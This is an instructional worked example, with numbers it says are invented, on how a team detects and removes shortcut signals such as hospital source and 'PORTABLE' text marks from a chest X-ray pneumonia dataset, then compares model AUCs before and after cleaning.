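Suppose a team has 10,000 chest radiographs from two hospitals for training a pneumonia model, and another 2,500 with the same mix for testing. All the numbers in this example are invented.

**1. Count the sources.** The team divides the training images by hospital and by type of machine.

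| Source | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, bedside | 900 | 300 |
| Hospital A, X-ray department | 600 | 1,200 |
| Hospital B, bedside | 200 | 650 |
| Hospital B, X-ray department | 300 | 5,850 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 |

Hospital A supplied 75% of the pneumonia images and 18.75% of the images without pneumonia. By the formula for a single marker, a model that identified only whether an image came from Hospital A would have an AUC of 0.78. A model that identified all four sources and ranked patients by each source's pneumonia rate would reach 0.84.

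In the second step, a radiologist examines 100 images from each of the table's eight cells. Bedside images from hospital A carry the word "PORTABLE". Six of the 100 healthy images from hospital B's X-ray department show children, so that cell probably contains about 350 images of children. None of the sampled pneumonia images shows a child, and the team removes all images of children from the dataset.

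**3. The team reviews poor images before rejecting them.** A quality check flags 12% of bedside images and 2% of the others. That is 150 pneumonia images (7.5%) and about 255 healthy ones (3.2%), so automatic rejection would remove pneumonia images at more than twice the rate of healthy ones. Reviewing all 405 at one minute each takes less than seven hours. The team discards only the few images in which nobody can see the lungs.

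**4. Recording the marks, then removing them.** A program reads the text on every image and stores it in a separate file. The team then removes the text with the same tool and settings for both groups. To check for traces, they train a small classifier on only the areas that contained text, comparing patients from the same source. Its AUC for pneumonia is 0.61 before removal and 0.51 afterwards.

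**5. Balance the training.** In each pass through the data, the network receives all 2,000 pneumonia images and, from each source, as many healthy images as pneumonia images. For bedside images at hospital A, the team uses each of the 300 healthy images three times. For the other sources, it draws a new random selection of healthy images in every pass. Source and label are then no longer correlated in the training data.

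The team trains one model on the original images in the ordinary way and another on the cleaned, balanced data. They test both on the held-out images and on 400 pneumonia patients and 400 others from a third hospital. They also train a version of each model on images with the lungs blacked out.

| Test | Original data (AUC) | Cleaned and balanced data (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images, all sources pooled | 0.93 | 0.86 |
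| Held-out images, average within each source | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Third hospital | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Lungs blacked out, average within each source | 0.69 | 0.58 |

The original data gives the better score in the first row, but much of that score comes from recognising the source. The second model is better at the third hospital, where the margin of error for each AUC is about 0.03.

**7. Editing the marks.** The team pastes "PORTABLE" onto 200 healthy images from the X-ray departments. This raises the first model's average predicted probability of pneumonia from 0.10 to 0.31, and the second model's from 0.10 to 0.11. Pasting a meaningless word of the same size has little effect on either model's score, so the first model had learned this particular mark.

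To find out which step helped, the team trained a third model on balanced data with the text left in. It scored 0.79 at the third hospital. Balancing therefore produced most of the gain, and the team could skip text removal in a larger collection if processing time were short.

**9. Recording what remains.** Even without the lungs, the second dataset gives an AUC of 0.58. The remaining signal could come from the heart and the patient's posture, or from a difference in sharpness. The team runs a sharpness detector on the two groups within each source and gets 0.56, which is too close to chance to show whether sharpness is the cause. They publish both figures with the dataset, along with the counts from the first three steps and the original images.
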